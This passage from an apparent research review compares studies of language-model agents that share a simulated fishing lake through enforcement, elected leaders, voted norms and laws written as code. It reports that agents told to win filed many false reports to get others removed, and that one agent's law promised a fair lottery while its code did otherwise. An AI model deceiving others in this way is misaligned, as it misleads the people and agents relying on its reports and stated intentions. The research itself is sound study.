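| Also removes agents who file false reports | 4.23 | 1.62 |
| Gives less weight to reporters with a poor record | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Same, with growing penalties for false reports | 4.47 | 1.91 |

The trained agents mostly reported real offenders, perhaps because overfishing by any agent reduced the trained agents' own future catch. Agents told to win filed so many false reports that, when every report led to removal, most of the group was gone within three rounds. The group ran out of agents, not fish, though the paper calls this a collapse of the fishery.

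The system in the last row resembles Ostrom's graduated sanctions. Every agent starts with a reliability of 2/3. One false report lowers it to 1/3 and a second to 1/6, so a single honest mistake lowers reliability less than repeated lying does. Removal, however, is not graduated. It also protects the stock even when the system removes the wrong agent, because each departure cuts the possible catch by up to 100 fish a round. A healthy lake would therefore not show that the enforcement had been fair or accurate.

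### Elected leaders

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, the agents write the policies themselves. Eight agents share a lake of 100 tons for up to six cycles. Four are candidates whose prompts give them personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive. At the start of each cycle, every candidate drafts a policy and the other four agents vote. The winning policy is only advice, and each agent then chooses its catch in private.

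The fish left after the harvest multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3. The average is 2, as in GovSim, but GovSim's limit of 50 tons is not safe here. After a catch of 50 tons, the lake refills completely only if the factor is at least 2, which happens half the time. On average it refills to 87.5 tons. One time in 20 the factor is below 1.1, which leaves less than 55 tons. Another catch of 50 would then push the stock below 5 tons and end the run. A good policy therefore has to leave a margin or adjust to the stock, and an election every cycle lets the group change it.

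The study included 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, some with groups of 20. Groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more fish in total than groups without leaders, and survived 128.6% longer. The table gives the mean survival time and the survival rate for two sets of runs in which the prompt asked agents to be honest.

| Leadership | GPT-4o, 8 agents | GPT-4.1, 20 agents |
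|---|---|---|
| No leader | 1.9 cycles, 0% | 1.0 cycles, 0% |
| Elected leader | 4.5 cycles, 63% | 5.6 cycles, 90% |
| Same prosocial leader throughout | 5.8 cycles, 90% | 6.0 cycles, 100% |
| Same competitive leader throughout | 1.1 cycles, 0% | 1.5 cycles, 10% |

Groups without a leader fished before they talked, as in GovSim, and the GPT-4.1 groups among them emptied the lake in the first cycle every time. Part of the gain from elections may therefore come from having guidance before the first harvest, though early guidance seems to have helped only when the leader favored restraint. Groups with a competitive leader also had guidance that early, but they lasted hardly any longer than those without one.

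Voters usually chose prosocial or altruistic candidates, but elected leaders did no better in these runs than a prosocial leader the experimenter appointed. Elections are more useful when nobody knows in advance which leader is good. Averaged over all four personalities, appointed leaders kept their groups going for less time than elected ones.

The candidates' personalities could also have produced the gain directly, because half the agents in each eight-agent group were candidates with assigned personalities and the leaderless groups had none. But in GPT-4o groups with one candidate of each type, the candidates took about 7 tons each per cycle, more than the 6.25 tons per agent that a full lake can replace at the average growth factor. The candidates' own restraint therefore can't explain why these groups lasted longer.

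When GPT-4o groups with elected leaders failed, they had lasted only 1.8 cycles on average. Most of them had at most one chance to replace a bad policy. The study limited runs to six cycles, so it can't show how long the surviving groups would have lasted.

### Norms that agents vote on

Gupta and colleagues give the agents no leaders and no starting advice on how many fish to catch. After each round, the agents vote on rules they have proposed, and the winning rule goes into everyone's prompt for the next round. Agents can fine others they judge to have broken the rule, and they can see how hard the others fish and how well they are doing.

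An agent chooses an effort from 0 to 1, and its catch is proportional to both its effort and the stock. The group therefore takes a share of the fish rather than a fixed number. Under the study's logistic law, the stock can withstand a constant share f only if

(1 − f)(1 + r) > 1

The share that gives the maximum sustainable yield is r/(2 + r). The table shows the results of these formulas for the two growth rates, using the study's listed capacity of 300 fish and group size of ten.

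| | Slow growth (r = 0.2) | Fast growth (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share the stock can withstand | 17% | 37.5% |
| Best share to take | 9% | 23% |
| Maximum sustainable yield per agent | 1.5 fish | 4.5 fish |

The agents know none of these figures. They also must eat a fixed amount each round, so the slow lake gives them less room to overfish and less food if they hold back.

Gupta and colleagues first tested both lakes with simple programs instead of language models. Altruistic programs lasted longest in the slow lake, but in the fast lake they sometimes starved from catching too little, and selfish or mixed groups did better. The language models partly followed this pattern. In the slow lake, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o survived longer when the prompt gave them altruistic starting beliefs, while smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting beliefs. In the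 fast lake, smaller models often did better with selfish beliefs, because with altruistic beliefs they sometimes starved while the stock was healthy.

Faster growth also widened the differences between models. The choice of model explained about 6% of the variation in survival time in the slow lake and 28% in the fast one. In the fast lake, DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o usually lasted about 30 rounds. This is likely because groups in the slow lake often failed before a model's ability to learn could make much difference.

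The following effort levels, from example norms that Gupta and colleagues give for the fast lake, show how long this learning took.

| Round | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 or lower |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.8 or lower |
| 30 | 0.6 | 0.6 or lower |
| 50 | 0.6–0.65 | 0.6 or lower |

Both groups started with a norm of fishing as hard as possible. DeepSeek-R1's agents found a lower target within 10 rounds, and their catches settled by rounds 15 to 20. GPT-4o's agents took about 30 rounds to reach a similar target. Gupta and colleagues describe GPT-4o's targets as essentially unchanged, but these examples show a slow fall.

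Groups in GovSim would not have this much time. Any constant overharvest empties the lake by month 6, before even DeepSeek-R1's group would have lowered its target. The logistic lake is slower, and catches there shrink along with the stock, so a group can start with a bad rule and still have time to correct it.

Gupta and colleagues tested which parts of the system helped by switching off the voting, the information about other agents' success, or both. They ran these tests with DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, and averaged the results over both lakes and all starting beliefs.

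| What agents could use | Mean survival time (rounds) |
|---|---|
| Voting only | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23.0 |
| Information about others' success only | 17.6 |
| Neither | 16.2 |

The paper compares these results with a figure of 21.0 rounds. The sample sizes implied by its statistical tests show that this is the average of all four settings, not the result with both. The 23.0 in the table follows from that average.

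Voting seems to have helped much more than watching successful neighbors. An agent that overfishes looks successful until the stock falls, so copying it can spread overfishing. Voting alone worked especially well for groups with selfish starting beliefs, which lasted 38.2 rounds. But it did little to help GPT-4o, whose groups lasted 16.7 rounds compared with 32.3 for the other two models. Agents can only vote on what the group proposes, and GPT-4o's proposals improved slowly.

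Gupta and colleagues limited runs to 50 rounds to reduce computing costs, after most groups in early trials had collapsed by about that point. They caution that short runs "may underrepresent the long-term dynamics of norm evolution". The limit particularly affects the results for DeepSeek-R1, because many of its groups had not collapsed when the run ended.

### Laws that agents write as code

The agents in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* have the most freedom. After each harvest, they discuss the situation, and each may propose a law as a short program. A law can limit catches, set penalties, move savings between members or remove a member from the fishery. The system tests each proposal on a copy of the game and lets its author fix errors. The agents then see a one-sentence summary and a preview of the immediate effects, and decide by majority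 vote. Once passed, a law runs automatically every round, so nobody has to enforce it.

No law can limit the first catch, but that does little harm here. If each of the five agents takes only the 7 tons it needs, 65 tons remain in the lake, more than enough for it to refill.

The study tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral, with five runs each, and compared groups that could pass laws with groups that could only talk. A group counts as surviving "intact" if it completes all 12 rounds and nobody starves. Expelled members don't count as starved, so a group that expels four of its five members can still be intact.

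| Lake capacity | Intact survival without laws | Intact survival with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 tons | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 tons | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 tons | 0.0% | 2.5% |

When fish were plentiful, 30 of 40 groups with laws stayed intact, compared with 21 of 40 without them. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time (p = .035), but correcting for the study's six comparisons raises the p-value to .211, so the gain could be due to chance. The change also varied by model. With laws, the number of intact groups rose from zero to four out of five for Claude Haiku 4.5 but fell from three to one for Mistral Small 4.

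In the lake that shrank to 56 tons, 19 of the 40 groups had passed a law after the first harvest, and nine more had one within the next two rounds. Only one of those 28 groups survived intact.

Catch limits were the most common proposal, but on the smallest lake they could not save a group without savings unless it became smaller. That lake can replace only 28 tons a round, and the five members need 35. The system rejects any limit that would starve a member, so the lowest limit it allows for members without savings is 7 tons each, which still drains the lake.

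### How delay makes a law harder to pass

Suppose the five agents have no savings, take 35 tons a round, and vote only for laws that keep them in the group. The lake's capacity falls from 100 tons to 85, 70 and then 56. The table shows how many members the group would have to remove at each capacity and the best vote result a law removing them could get.

| Vote held after harvest | Stock before the next harvest (tons) | Members it can feed | Members to remove | Best possible vote |
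|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56 | 4 | 1 | 4–1 in favor |
| 4 | 42 | 3 | 2 | 3–2 in favor |
| 5 | 14 | 1 | 4 | 4–1 against |

After the third harvest, removing one member is enough. Two rounds later, the group would have to remove four, and the law could not pass unless at least two of those four voted to leave. Delay reduces both the number of fish and the number of members with a reason to vote for the law. The agents in the study could save and vary their catches, but GPT-5.4 Mini's groups behaved much like the group in this example. They averaged exactly 35 tons a round when fish were plentiful, and all their runs in the smallest lake ended after seven rounds.

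The actual votes were even less favorable. In the smallest lake, agents proposed 118 laws whose previews named the members who would have to leave, and they passed two. Ninety-one of these proposals would have removed at least two members. Agents facing removal voted in favor 6% of the time, and those who would have stayed did so only 18% of the time.

One of the two laws that passed saved the only intact group. It came in the sixth round and removed four of the five members, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. The author promised a fair lottery in its notes, but the code kept whichever member had been active for the fewest rounds.

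Across the study, all seven groups that first removed someone in the first three rounds survived intact, compared with one of the six that waited until at least the seventh round. Chance alone would rarely produce a split this clear, and it fits the arithmetic above, in which removing one member is enough only up to the third vote. But groups that acted early may also have been better at managing the lake in other ways, and the comparison leaves out groups that first removed someone in rounds four to six. To test whether early removal itself saves a group, an experimenter would have to impose the same removal at different times on otherwise similar groups.

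A separate experiment shows why agents might put off the decision. The researchers took a law from one of the runs and varied when it would remove a member and whether the ballot named that member. The table gives the share of votes in favor.

| When the law removes a member | Member not named | Member named |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| In a future crisis | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Delay increased support more than leaving out the name did. In an earlier round of the experiment, about two-thirds of the agents voting on the delayed, unnamed version mentioned the removal in their explanations, so the agents had not simply missed what the law would do.

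But the delayed law, the version agents were willing to pass, took effect only when the stock fell to 10 tons. By then the stock could replace just 5 tons a round, too little to sustain even one member, who needs 7. In the main games, groups adopted 66 delayed laws, but removals followed only 24 of them.

### More fish, more thinking or no vote

The study changed the institution in three further tests, all in the lake that shrank to 56 tons. Each had 40 runs.

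| Change | Intact survival |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| One agent can pass laws without a vote | 15.0% |
| Agents reason at length before deciding | 27.5% |
| Group starts with 100 tons in a shared treasury | 27.5% |

Letting one agent decide removed the need for a majority, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Four of the six intact groups came from a single model, Qwen 3.5 122B. In the groups run by Claude Haiku 4.5 and both GPT-5.4 models, the agent in charge never proposed removing anyone, so the vote was not the obstacle for these models.

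Longer reasoning helped agents propose and accept such laws. With it, they passed 62% of all the laws they proposed, compared with 24% without it. All 11 intact groups had removed members, and the groups that reached the last round had only about two members left on average. This counts as success under the study's definition, but many people would not call the result an intact community.

With the treasury, groups could survive without removing anyone, and 10 of the 11 intact groups kept all five members. From the fourth round on, the lake's yield was 7 tons a round less than the group needed, or 63 tons over the nine remaining rounds. The treasury could cover this whole shortfall, but only if the group passed a law to distribute what it held. Members also had to catch less once they received payments, or the lake would still run out.

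Most groups did not build rules in time. GPT-5.4 Nano's agents proposed no valid laws, and GPT-5.4 Mini's agents passed most of the laws they proposed but still lost every run. All five Qwen 3.5 Flash groups survived with every member. With the treasury, the group did not have to choose who must leave, but it still had to coordinate its payments with its catches.

### Was the limit time, votes or scarcity?

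Groups that emptied the lake before their first meeting, such as the leaderless GPT-4.1 groups, had no time to make a rule. Holding the discussion before the first harvest, or limiting the first catch, would give such groups a chance to make one, but would not ensure that the rule was good.

After the first harvest, agents usually had less trouble passing a rule quickly than finding a good one. Gupta and colleagues' agents had a norm almost immediately but needed 10 to 30 rounds to find a sensible one. In the shrinking lake, many groups passed a law after the first harvest, but it usually could not make up the shortage.

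Voting was a serious obstacle when the remedy was to remove a member, but it wasn't the only one, since most groups still failed when one agent could decide alone. Scarcity made the vote necessary and left only a few rounds in which a mild law would work. But even a treasury large enough to cover the shortage saved only about a quarter of the groups. The best-supported answer is that these agents can make rules in time, but often fail to find and adopt one that fits the resource before it runs down.
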